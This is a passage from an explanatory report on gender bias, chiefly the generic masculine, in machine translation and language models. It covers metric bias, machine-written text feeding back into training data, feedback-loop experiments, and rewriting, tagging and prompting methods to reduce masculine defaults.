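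When the sentence revealed the gender, the programs sometimes chose the wrong version, and most did so more often for women. CometKiwi 22, a widely used program, chose wrongly in 11% of cases and made 1.7 errors on women for every error on men. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 16% of cases, with a ratio of 1.15. When the clue was in the preceding sentence, GPT-4o's error rate rose to 44% and its ratio to 2.6.

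*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 language pairs, using the ambiguous occupation texts from the French and Greek study. Claude wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each translation, and all ten programs in the analysis scored the two versions differently. They favoured the masculine for jobs such as ship's engineer and plumber and the feminine for jobs such as midwife and childcare worker, but the preferences for the masculine were stronger. Averaged over the programs, the largest gap in favour of the masculine was 18% of the range of scores, compared with 7% for the feminine.

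Not all of this is bias against women. With English as the source, the average gap between the two versions was largest in Icelandic, where Ingimundarson and colleagues found feminine forms that Claude had invented, such as a word for a woman writer. In another pair, the only difference was the label "(fem.)" after an identical noun. A program is right to give such sentences a lower score. The gaps for Spanish and French are better evidence of bias, since feminine occupational nouns are common in both languages, but those gaps were among the smallest of the eleven.

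Zaranis and colleagues also found that filtering a parallel corpus by a minimum score on these metrics removed feminine translations more often than equally valid masculine ones. Using the scores to pick the best of several candidate translations improved overall quality but made the output more masculine. A masculine preference in the scoring program can therefore bias a translation system both through the sentences it learns from and when it selects a translation.

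## How machine-written text returns to the training data

Schiebinger (2014) wrote in *Nature* that Google Translate repeatedly called her "he" when she used it to translate Spanish newspaper interviews with her into English. She attributed this to "he" being more common than "she" on the web. Spanish sentences often have no subject pronoun, so the program may have had to supply one.

Frequency can explain the masculine default but not a feedback loop. The loop needs a further step, which her column does not claim: people publish such translations, the extra masculine forms join the web, and later systems learn from them. The "he" in her interviews was simply a mistake about a particular woman, but a generic masculine could travel the same way. For that to happen:

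1. People must publish what the systems write.
2. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must pick it up.
3. Developers' filters must keep it.
4. Developers must train new models on it.
5. The training must shift the new models' choices away from what human text alone would have taught them.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They used programs that detect wording typical of language models. To correct for errors, they estimated how often the programs flag human writing, using pages from before 2022, and how often they miss machine writing, using texts of known origin. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6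 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

Two other projects report figures that look inconsistent with this one. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English websites from the Internet Archive and judged each page by its longest paragraph. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) describes a study of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports Pew's overall result.

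| Estimate by | What it covers | Date | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with no English | August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | about 10% |
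| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |

Machine-written text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the whole web, which still holds many old pages. The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector. Pew reports the raw share that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors, used a second detector for English and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The corrected figure deserves more weight, but the estimates depend heavily on the method.

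These figures count pages, not the words a model wrote, so a page that a chatbot only polished counts the same as one it wrote from scratch. If a French author wrote *les étudiants* and a chatbot corrected the spelling elsewhere, the page is counted even though the generic masculine came from the author. The 17% for pages without English combines French, German and Spanish with every other language, so it is only a rough guide to the languages where the generic masculine is most common.

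Machine translation has been adding text to the web for much longer. Free online translation dates from 1997, about when researchers began collecting web text to train translation systems. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations, using Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. It found a translation in at least one other language for 17.5% of the French sentences and 9.4% of the English ones. These shares include originals and human translations, so they do not show how much of the French was machine-translated.

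Translations that existed in eight or more languages averaged 68.3 for quality, against 74.5 for those in only two. Thompson and colleagues treat this lower quality as evidence of machine translation. They conclude that machines produced most of the translations that exist in many languages, and that these translations make up a large part of all web text in languages with little text of their own. Many seem to come from low-quality English articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work.

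Machine-translated articles often address or describe people whose gender is not specified. Translation systems mostly use the masculine for these people, but a human translator following the generic masculine convention might do the same. The number of masculine forms on translated pages therefore overstates how many are due to machine translation.

### What crawlers and filters keep

It is easiest to show that crawlers collect machine-written text, because the pages that Visokay, Thompson and their colleagues counted come from a crawler's archive. Developers filter the same archive and take much of their pretraining text from it. It is less clear how much machine-written text gets through the filters.

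Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, a program developers use to build parallel corpora from web text, favours machine translations. It converts sentences in different languages into embeddings and treats two sentences as translations of each other if their embeddings are close enough. On professional test material with both human and machine translations, LASER scored the machine translations as closer to the original in all seven language directions, by about 2.8 points on average. This may be because LASER grew out of a small translation model. Zaranis and colleagues found that quality scores favour masculine forms. If developers filter a parallel corpus with both LASER and quality scores, it could therefore contain too many machine translations and, among them, too many masculine ones.

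Other filters work against the loop. The developers of ParaCrawl, a parallel corpus taken from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for detecting the output of common translation plug-ins remove most of the sentence pairs they collect in smaller languages. Developers of language models often repeat books and Wikipedia articles several times in the training data, which reduces the share of all other text. Machine-written text is also most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, and on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Giving preference to well-linked or institutional sites would let in less of it.

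Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers worried about training their translation system on its own translations. In work published in 2011, the Google researchers described a watermark, a pattern in the output that a program can recognise later, to help keep such text out of the training data.

### Training text that developers generate on purpose

Machine-written text can also reach a model without passing through the web, because developers have models write training examples. In the self-instruct method, a model starts from a few instructions written by people and produces many more like them. Another example is the set of French requests and answers from GPT-3.5 that Doyen and Todirascu used.

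Dolezal and colleagues expect machine-written web pages to affect pretraining but to leave post-training largely alone, because developers mostly create new data for that stage. If a model writes this new data, however, its masculine forms still enter the next model's training, and they may make up a large part of a small dataset. A developer who wants *les étudiants et les étudiantes* can ask the generating model to write it, or discard answers that don't use it, but nobody can do this for the whole web.

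### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation shows how the share of machine-written text and the way a system picks its words combine. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let *h* be the masculine share of the forms in human text where gender is open, *m* the masculine share in a model's output, and *a* the proportion of the next corpus that the model wrote. The masculine share of the next corpus is then

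(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*

Suppose *h* is 0.80, *a* is 0.3, and each model learns the share in its corpus exactly. The program then samples at a temperature of 0.5, which by the earlier formula raises 0.80 to 0.94. The next corpus has a masculine share of 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.94, or 0.842. A model trained on it writes masculine forms 96.6% of the time, which gives 0.850 in the following round. The share then settles near 0.851.

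Most of the change comes in the first round, because each new corpus is still 70% human text with a share of 0.80. Even a system that always chose the masculine could not raise the share above 0.86. The limit depends heavily on *a*:

| Machine-written share of each corpus | Masculine share after one round | Share where it settles |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| 30% | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0.871 | 0.893 |
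| 80% | 0.913 | 0.959 |
| 100% | 0.941 | 1 |

When models train only on machine-written text, no human-written text pulls the masculine share back down, and it reaches 0.996 after two rounds. The process exaggerates any majority, so if an occupation starts out mostly feminine, as nursing might with *infirmière*, its feminine share would grow instead. The masculine-to-feminine ratio of the whole corpus could then stay about the same while each occupation became more one-sided.

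The loop has no effect on the share of masculine forms if the model samples at a temperature of 1, because its output then has the same share as the corpus, whatever the value of *a*. The loop can also lower the share. If post-training led the model to write masculine forms only half the time, the share in the corpus would fall to 0.71 when *a* is 0.3 and stay there for as long as the model kept writing them at that rate.

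Figures from the previous sections suggest that machine-written text could either lower or raise the share of masculine forms in later corpora. In the French answers, generic masculines made up about 56% of the models' nouns for people and 61% of the Wikipedia users'. If models wrote 17% of the next French corpus, the share of generic masculines would drop by less than one percentage point. In the English animal stories, 95% of the models' gendered animals were masculine, compared with 75% of people's. If models wrote a third of all such stories, the masculine share would rise from 75% to about 82%. These are rough estimates, because the share of pages is not the share of text and the people and the models were not writing exactly the same things.

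### Repeated training on a model's own labels

Taori and Hashimoto ran this feedback loop in experiments, though mostly with pictures. They used photographs that people had labelled with the activity shown and who was doing it, and concentrated on activities in which 60% to 80% of those pictured were women, such as cooking. They trained a model on 20,000 images, then added 5,000 new ones per round and retrained it from scratch each time. The latest model labelled either half or four fifths of the new images, and people had labelled the rest.

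Women made up about 70% of the people in the human labels, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share was 95% where the model had labelled half of the new images and 97% where it had labelled four fifths. For activities where only 20% to 40% of the people were women, the share of female predictions fell below 10%. The loop pushed the predictions for each activity towards its majority gender, as in the toy model.

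The accumulated labels added to the imbalance, but much of it arose because each new model exaggerated the skew in its training data. In the half-and-half version, the model had labelled 40,000 of the 100,000 images by the end. Even if it had labelled every person in them female, the training labels would have been only about 82% female, while 95% of its predictions were female.

The paper also proves a limit on how far such a loop can go. Let δ be the most by which any model's output departs from the data it learned from, and let each round add *m* examples from people and *k* from the model. The output can then never depart from the original human data by more than

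δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

When people and the model supply equal numbers of examples, the limit is 2δ, and when the model supplies four fifths, it is 5δ. The limit is useful only if δ is small. For the photographs, δ was about 20 points at the start, so the limit soon passed 100% and became uninformative. In another test with pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, δ was tiny, and the share of dogs in the predictions rose by less than one point over 90 rounds.

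A third test used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to finish sentences over 13 rounds. One version sampled its words, and the other searched for the most likely wording overall. The researchers counted quotation marks because the repetitive outputs were full of them. The average per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. This matches the toy model's prediction and suggests that a translation system that returns its most likely wording is at more risk than a chatbot that samples.

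The first model wrote toxic text less often than people had in the original data, and the search lowered the toxic share further, from 14.5% to 11.5%. A loop magnifies any difference between the model's text and human text, whether it is an increase or a decrease.

### A model that writes from its own output

Two recent studies of small language models seem to reach opposite conclusions about gender. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) tested whether gender bias grows or settles when a model keeps writing from its own output. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each, and then did the same with the new instructions for two more generations, the last of which contained 6,250. The team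 repeated this with starting sets with low, medium or high levels of gender stereotyping.

The study measured bias in two main ways. The first counts how often instructions containing gendered words pair a stereotype with its usual gender, such as "she" with a nurse. The second compares each instruction's embedding with the average embeddings of male-associated and female-associated instructions, and flags the instruction as biased if it is much closer to one average than the other.

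| Starting set | Flagged by embedding, start | Flagged by embedding, third generation | Stereotyped pairs, start | Stereotyped pairs, third generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

Bias, as measured by embeddings, rose from a low start and fell from a higher one. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model's output settles at a natural level of about 0.11 to 0.13. The data only partly support this. The set that started higher was still at 0.203 after three generations, and stereotyped pairs became more common in two of the three sets. The low starting value of 0.080 also represents only four of 50 instructions, so one more would have raised it by 0.02.

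The model was also never trained on its own output. Its probabilities were the same in the third generation as in the first, and only its instructions had changed. Under those conditions, the influence of the starting set should fade and leave the model's own tendencies, so some settling follows from the design.

### A model that trains on its own output

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did retrain the model. They started with 27,752 English biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 professions, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small Alibaba model, on them. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training text for the next round, for five rounds. They varied two things:

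- **Starting point of each round:** The team either continued with the model from the previous round or went back to the same earlier model each time and trained it on the new text.
- **Writing method:** The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so that it wrote about half of the text, or wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples.

To measure bias, the team showed the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and had it choose between the right profession and a related one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men. They squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root, so that differences in opposite directions did not cancel. A result of 0 would mean the model was equally accurate for both genders in every profession.

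| Training text and method | After human text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same model continues, half-written biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model continues, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Fresh start, half-written biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh start, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
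| Human biographies throughout | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run |

The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points when the model kept training on human biographies (last row), but rose in the first round in all four versions trained on machine-written ones. The change was uneven across professions. In the first version in the table, the model recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones after training on human text. This difference grew to 39.9 points after one round of machine-written text and 49.0 after five. Attorneys alone account for more than half of the net rise in the first round.

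Proskurina and colleagues say that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse, the gradual deterioration of models that train on other models' output. The first-round results support this claim. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points and in one version did not fall.

The later rounds are harder to interpret. MMLU accuracy dropped from 42.1% to 33.8% in four rounds in the first version, but it also dropped to 34.6% with human biographies alone. Most of the loss therefore probably came from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. The paper also cites improving perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, as a sign that nothing seemed wrong. But the team measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement could mean that the machine-written biographies had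 become more predictable.

In the version with whole biographies and a continuing model, the gap returned almost to its starting value. By then, MMLU accuracy was 24.6%, about chance level for four-option questions, and accuracy on professions had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7%. The model may have treated women and men more alike only because it had become worse at the task.

### Where the two studies disagree

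Kattamuri and colleagues argue that growth is not inevitable, while Proskurina and colleagues report growth, but they tested different loops. Repeated prompting doesn't change the model, whereas retraining changes the probabilities it uses to write the next round's text. Only retraining corresponds to machine-written pages entering a new training corpus. Repeated prompting is closer to how a developer might generate a large set of examples at once.

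The results also differ less than the conclusions do. Stereotyped pairs became more common in two of the Gemma runs. In the biography experiment, both fresh-start versions show a jump in the first round, after which one shows no steady climb and the other climbs slowly and unevenly. The toy model predicts levelling off after an early jump when human text stays in the mix, and both methods of writing kept some human text, as openings or as examples. The clearest continued growth came from a model that carried its changes from round to round, which commercial developers would not normally do using only the model's own output.

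These experiments measure occupations, stereotypes and labels on photographs, and none of them tracks the use of the generic masculine. The pronouns in an English biography refer to a particular person. A model that confuses female attorneys with paralegals has learned a stereotype, but that is little evidence of whether it would write *les avocats* for a mixed group.

The same design could test the convention. Researchers could train a model on French text, have it answer questions about people in general, mix the answers with human text in known proportions and retrain it for several rounds. Counting generic masculines, paired forms and neutral nouns separately in each round would show whether the generic masculine becomes more common and which forms it replaces. Parallel runs at different temperatures would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of how the model samples words.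 The researchers would also need to exclude references to particular men from the counts, as Doyen and Todirascu tried to do.

### When people take up a model's wording

The toy model assumes that human writing stays the same, but people also write with these systems and read their output. The systems influence human writing most directly through editing. Models sometimes add a "he" when they edit, as in the rewriting study by Kotek and colleagues, so someone who asks a chatbot to polish a text may publish a "he" that was not in the draft. The text then goes onto the web under that person's name, and a corpus builder who took it for human writing would count the model's "he" as human usage.

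These web surveys and training experiments do not measure whether people carry such habits into their unaided writing. Visokay and colleagues argue that machine-written pages increasingly set the conventions for how institutions write to the public, but their data show only how common the pages are. Doyen and Todirascu found influence in the other direction, from the user's wording to the model's. A direct test would compare how unaided writing changes over several months in people who use a chatbot and in people who do not.

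There is some reason to doubt that chatbots' influence on usage would be strong, since grammar books never drove singular "they" out of spoken English. But chatbots, unlike grammar books, supply finished sentences that people can copy.

Even a weak influence of the model on people's writing would matter in the toy model, because human text keeps the share near 0.851. If people's own share moved a tenth of the way towards the model's in each round, with everything else unchanged, the masculine share of the corpus would pass 0.90 in the fifth round, reach 0.94 in the tenth, and keep rising towards 1. A smaller shift would also push the share towards 1, but more slowly, unless something else changed people's habits, as the campaigns against generic "he" did in English after 1970.

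## Ways to change the data, the model or the output

Developers can reduce masculine defaults by rewriting the training text, by changing what a model learns from it, or by instructing a trained model and correcting its output. Rewriting the text comes first and could affect everything the model learns, but it is hard to do well because a program has to recognise generic masculines in billions of sentences.

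### Rewriting English pronouns

Two teams published programs in 2021 that turn gendered English into neutral English. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", which should become "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". A simple list of replacements cannot do this, because "her" becomes "their" in "her pen" but "them" in "belongs to her". Verbs also depend on their subjects. In the example, "grows" becomes "grow" because its subject is now "they", but "is" stays the same because its subject is still "dream".

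Sun and colleagues wrote an algorithm that replaces words with only one neutral equivalent, finds the subject of each verb, and chooses between "their" and "them" by picking the sentence that is more probable under GPT-2. They ran it on 15 million gendered sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small translation-style model on the resulting pairs. Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, took the same approach with about 2.3 million sentences from Reddit.

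Both teams measured word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to match a human-checked reference sentence, divided by the length of that sentence. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' trained model had a rate of 0.18% on film subtitles, or about one error per 550 words. Most remaining errors involved verbs. Sun and colleagues' algorithm produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", and *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) lists "Does they come" among GPT-3.5's errors.

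These low rates measure grammar, not whether a pronoun needed changing. Both programs replace every "he" and "she", so "Any traveller may lose his ticket" and "My uncle lost his ticket" would both get "their". A corpus rewritten this way would lose its references to particular women along with its generic masculines. Sun and colleagues left out sentences about more than one person because "they" could then refer to either. Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot single out one person in a sentence.

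Another way to change the data is to add a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, so that "he" becomes "she" and "father" becomes "mother". This evens out stereotypes and how often each gender is mentioned. It does not remove the generic masculine, because a sentence with a generic "he" stays in the corpus and its copy only adds a generic "she".

### One French sentence through a rewrite

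In French a rewriter has to change nouns and everything that agrees with them. Doyen and Todirascu's *GeNRe*, published in 2025, replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns such as *la police*, whose grammatical gender does not depend on who belongs to the group. Its dictionary pairs 315 collective nouns with masculine plurals. The sentence "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal chaque mois" (avid readers support the newspaper every month) goes through four steps:

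1. The program finds *lecteurs* (readers) in the dictionary, which supplies *lectorat* (readership).
2. A grammar analyser looks for the words that depend on *lecteurs*, which are *les*, *assidus* and *financent*.
3. The program inserts *lectorat* and changes the article to *le*.
4. It makes the adjective and the verb singular, which gives *assidu* and *finance*.

The result is "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal chaque mois". Half of the eight words have changed, and the verb would stay plural after a singular noun if the second step missed it. The program made this error in a test sentence, writing *l'actorat local qui veulent participer* (the local group of actors who want to take part) instead of *qui veut*.

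The rewrite can also change the meaning. In a sentence about soldiers from Niger destroying an armoured vehicle, the program replaced *les soldats nigériens* with *l'armée nigérienne* (the army of Niger), which attributed the act to the army as a whole rather than to some of its soldiers.

The greater danger is that *GeNRe* has no step for deciding whether a masculine plural is generic. If *les danseurs* refers to two brothers, the rewrite replaces it with *le ballet*, and the reader no longer learns they are men. The dictionary lists only masculine plurals, so *les danseuses* would stay unchanged. Rewriting a whole corpus this way would therefore hide the gender of some all-male groups but not of all-female ones.

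Doyen and Todirascu tested several systems against 500 sentences they had rewritten by hand, half from Wikipedia and half from the European Parliament. The table lists the systems' word error rates beside those of the English programs.

| System | Test text | Unchanged text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sun and colleagues, algorithm | Mixed English | 12.40% | 0.63% |
| Sun and colleagues, trained model | Mixed English | 12.40% | 0.99% |
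| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, trained model | English subtitles | 14.09% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, trained model | English Reddit posts | 11.02% | 0.02% |
| *GeNRe*, rules | French Wikipedia | 12.61% | 4.03% |
| *GeNRe*, rules | French parliamentary text | 12.45% | 3.81% |
| Claude 3 Opus with the dictionary | French Wikipedia | 12.61% | 4.70% |
| Claude 3 Opus without the dictionary | French Wikipedia | 12.61% | 13.87% |

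A rate of 4% means about one wrong word in 25. Without the dictionary, the output of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was no closer to the references than the unchanged text was. This is partly because the measure counts a good rewrite with a different noun as an error, but the model also chose nouns that do not fit, such as *négoce* (business) for merchants.

This rewrite removes a generic masculine, but its replacement, *lectorat*, is also a masculine noun. A ratio based on grammatical form, like those for the Spanish corpora, might therefore not change at all.

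No one has tested whether a language model pretrained on text rewritten by *GeNRe* would use fewer generic masculines. The nearest evidence is from English. In the experiment by Bartl and colleagues, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on gender-neutral text did not share the other small models' masculine lean.

### Neutral wording against preserved meaning

Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) scored neutrality and meaning separately in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*. In "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed), almost every word is masculine. A neutral version, "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" (every member of the Senate has received the information), needs a new subject and a new verb.

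The team had a range of models rewrite 750 Italian sentences from the European Parliament, with eight worked examples and four versions of the instructions. GPT-4o then classified each result as gender-neutral or not. The program BERTScore measured how similar each result was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 100 is identical. Rewrites by professionals averaged 93.3, and the team took 87.9 as the lower end of the human range.

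| Model | Sentences made neutral, worst to best instructions | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7%–89.1% | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.9%–57.2% | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 42.7%–54.7% | 92.8 |
| Inclusively (built for this task) | 38.8% | 96.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.9%–25.6% | 97.0 |
| Minerva 7B (Italian model) | 20.7%–22.8% | 88.3 |

The smallest Qwen model has the best similarity score because it barely changed most sentences. GPT-4.1 scored well on both measures, but changing only the instructions moved its neutrality by 15 points. Size also mattered in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), where Llama 3.1 70B turned *i politici* (the politicians) into *le persone con ruoli politici* and smaller models struggled.

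Piergentili and colleagues then trained six small and medium models on 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, many of them machine-written. Four of the six scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B on neutrality, but they also added content that was not in the original. When the team kept only the half of the pairs that were closest in meaning, the models learned to copy. Similarity returned to the human range, but two models became less neutral than they had been with instructions alone. Filtering training pairs by a similarity score can therefore remove the changes the model should learn.

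All 750 test sentences contained gendered wording that the meaning did not require, so the percentages measure how often a model neutralises when it should. They do not measure how often it would also neutralise a reference to a particular senator whom the text identifies as a man.

### Gender tags in translation training

Developers of translation systems can add information to the text without changing its wording. In 2018, Eva Vanmassenhove's team introduced tags that label the speaker's gender. In an invented example, the training data pair "FEMALE I am tired" with the Italian *Sono stanca* and "MALE I am tired" with *Sono stanco*. The probability of each ending then depends on the label, so whoever sets the label when using the system determines the ending.

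The method needs the speaker's gender both during training and in use. It suits text with a known speaker but does little for the generic masculine. For "The teachers met on Monday", a masculine tag gives *los profesores* in Spanish, as before, and a feminine tag gives *las profesoras*, which wrongly excludes any men in the group. A third tag for mixed groups would work only if the parallel corpus contained enough paired or neutral translations to learn from.

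Vanmassenhove and colleagues also describe ways to control the output of a trained system. One adds a phrase during translation that reveals the speaker's gender. Another switches individual units inside the network on or off, but gender was the hardest feature to control this way, with a success rate of 21%. Manna and colleagues judge such earlier remedies only partly effective and difficult to apply to today's much larger models.

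### Fine-tuning on rewritten text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset. It can shift a model's output quickly, as the retraining on stories about women showed, but that retraining changed whom the stories were about. To change the wording for mixed groups, developers need examples that differ only in that wording.

Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, compiled such examples for Polish. Two annotators rewrote laws, news, stories and other texts by hand and a third reviewed their work, producing 23,532 training examples. About 78% of the changes name both genders, in full or in shortened spellings. Unlike the English and French programs, the model must change generic masculines but leave masculine nouns that refer to a man or an all-male group. It must also leave *wujek* (uncle)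 and *rodzic* (parent), since *rodzic* is grammatically masculine but also used for mothers.

The researchers scored only the words that a rewrite should change, using an F-score from 0 to 100. The best model, the Polish Bielik-11B, scored 0.52 before training and 68.68 after. It made 65% of the required changes, and 73% of the changes it made matched a human version. Its accuracy on a general Polish knowledge test fell by only 0.82 points, to 55.74%. The F-score counts all kinds of mistakes together, so it does not measure how often the model used a feminine or paired form for a particular man.

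Translation from English into gender-inclusive Polish remained difficult. On human-written test pairs, the fine-tuned versions scored 29 to 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the model without fine-tuning scored 41. Gender barely affects BLEU scores, so the drop mostly reflects poorer translation. The human-written training set for this task was small, and adding machine translations to it did not close the gap on the human-written test.

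The proofreading scores also cover only requests for an inclusive version, so they do not show whether the model uses fewer generic masculines in ordinary answers, such as those about taxes or medicines.

### Instructions to the model

Instructing a language model is much cheaper than retraining it. Companies that build on a model usually give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every request. *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) tested whether a system prompt can reduce gendered wording in German.

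One experiment used 50 situations from work, everyday life and similar settings, each written in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered all 150 requests twice, first without a system prompt and then with one. The system prompt contained instructions to avoid the generic masculine, to prefer forms such as *Mitarbeitende* ("employees", a noun formed from a participle, with the same plural for all genders), and to use equal numbers of women's and men's names. Llama 3.3 70B then classified every answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed.

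| Measure | No system prompt | Prompt for neutral wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers with neutral or inclusive forms | 12% | 42% |
| Answers whose gender matched the request | 47% | 24% |

The instruction raised the number of neutral or inclusive answers from about 18 to 63 out of 150, so most answers still did not follow it. The fall in matching answers is partly intended, since a request with a generic masculine should no longer produce a masculine answer. But a third of the requests used feminine forms, and a neutral answer to a question about an actress drops the gender the user specified. A model that always wrote neutrally would have matched the 50 neutral requests, or 33% of all requests. The actual rate was only 24%, probably because paired forms and asterisks count as mixed and so match none of the three versions.

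The classifier gave the same labels 99% of the time when the researchers ran it again. This shows that it is consistent, but they checked its accuracy only by judging whether the labels were plausible. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than current chatbots, and GPT-4.1's Italian results suggest that a stronger model would follow the instruction more often.

The Polish experiment gives less reason to rely on prompts. Detailed guidelines raised the score of the Bielik-11B model that had not been fine-tuned only from 0.52 to about 3, and fine-tuned Polish models did worse with the guidelines than without them. However, the Polish measure requires particular words, while the German one accepts any neutral form.

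### Offering two translations or a neutral one

A translation service can avoid choosing a gender by showing both versions. A user translating "the doctor" into Spanish would see *la médica* and *el médico* and pick the right one. Sun and colleagues cite Google's 2018 work on such alternatives and suggest adding a neutral version. Coverage was incomplete for years. In May 2021, Vanmassenhove and colleagues entered the Spanish sentence *Trabaja en una empresa*, which has no subject pronoun, and Google Translate, Bing and DeepL all returned only "He works in a company".

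Paired output works when a short text is about one person and the user knows that person's gender. A sentence about three people of unknown gender has eight possible versions. When a website translates its pages automatically, nobody chooses between the versions. For groups, paired output fails in the same way as the tags do.

Gender-neutral translation covers those cases. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested it from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, with 1,500 parliamentary sentences per language. Half of the English sentences leave gender open and should be translated neutrally. The other half specify a gender, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he", which the translation should keep, so the test penalises systems that use neutral wording everywhere.

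Five open models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They labelled most sentences correctly and reliably used the right gender when it was known. When the gender was unspecified, they often labelled the sentence "neutral" but translated it with a masculine form. For many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the sentences labelled neutral got a neutral translation. The largest models did better, particularly with detailed guidelines, and Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall. GPT-4o judged the translations and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

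An analysis of Qwen's internal weighting suggests that it labelled sentences as neutral unless they contained words like "he" or "her". That rule works in this test, where every gendered sentence contains such a word, but it would fail if only the previous sentence showed that the person was a woman.

Even professional translators found neutral wording difficult. For "Pensioners are in favour", a Spanish translator avoided *los pensionistas* by writing *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* (there are pensioners who are in favour), which turns a general statement into one about some pensioners. When three translators neutralised the same sentences, all three agreed on the wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

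### Whether to intervene

The main reason to intervene is the evidence that many readers think of men first after a masculine form. *ConGA* also raises the concern that masculine translations will re-enter training data, and Schmidt and Hess suggest that users reinforce the pattern by phrasing requests in the masculine, a style that models copy. The evidence on readers is considerably stronger than the evidence for such a feedback loop.

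Supporters of intervention disagree, as the English reformers did, about what should replace the masculine. Some prefer pairs because they make women visible, and others prefer neutral wording because it leaves nobody out. *GeNRe* uses neutral wording partly because French speakers object to it less than to new spellings, though Doyen and Todirascu concede that it seems to counter the male bias less effectively. The German celebrity experiment also suggests this. The animal stories show that neutral output can coexist with a strong preference for male characters, which is another reason for caution. Finkley and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their revisions presented inclusive wording as something for women and trans people and not as a normal default.

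Opponents can argue that translators should convey what the author wrote, and the example of the Spanish pensioners shows that neutral wording can alter a claim. This objection has more force for translating and editing someone else's words than for a chatbot's own answers. Opponents can also point out that French writers mostly use the generic masculine, so a chatbot that always wrote pairs would not write like most of its users.

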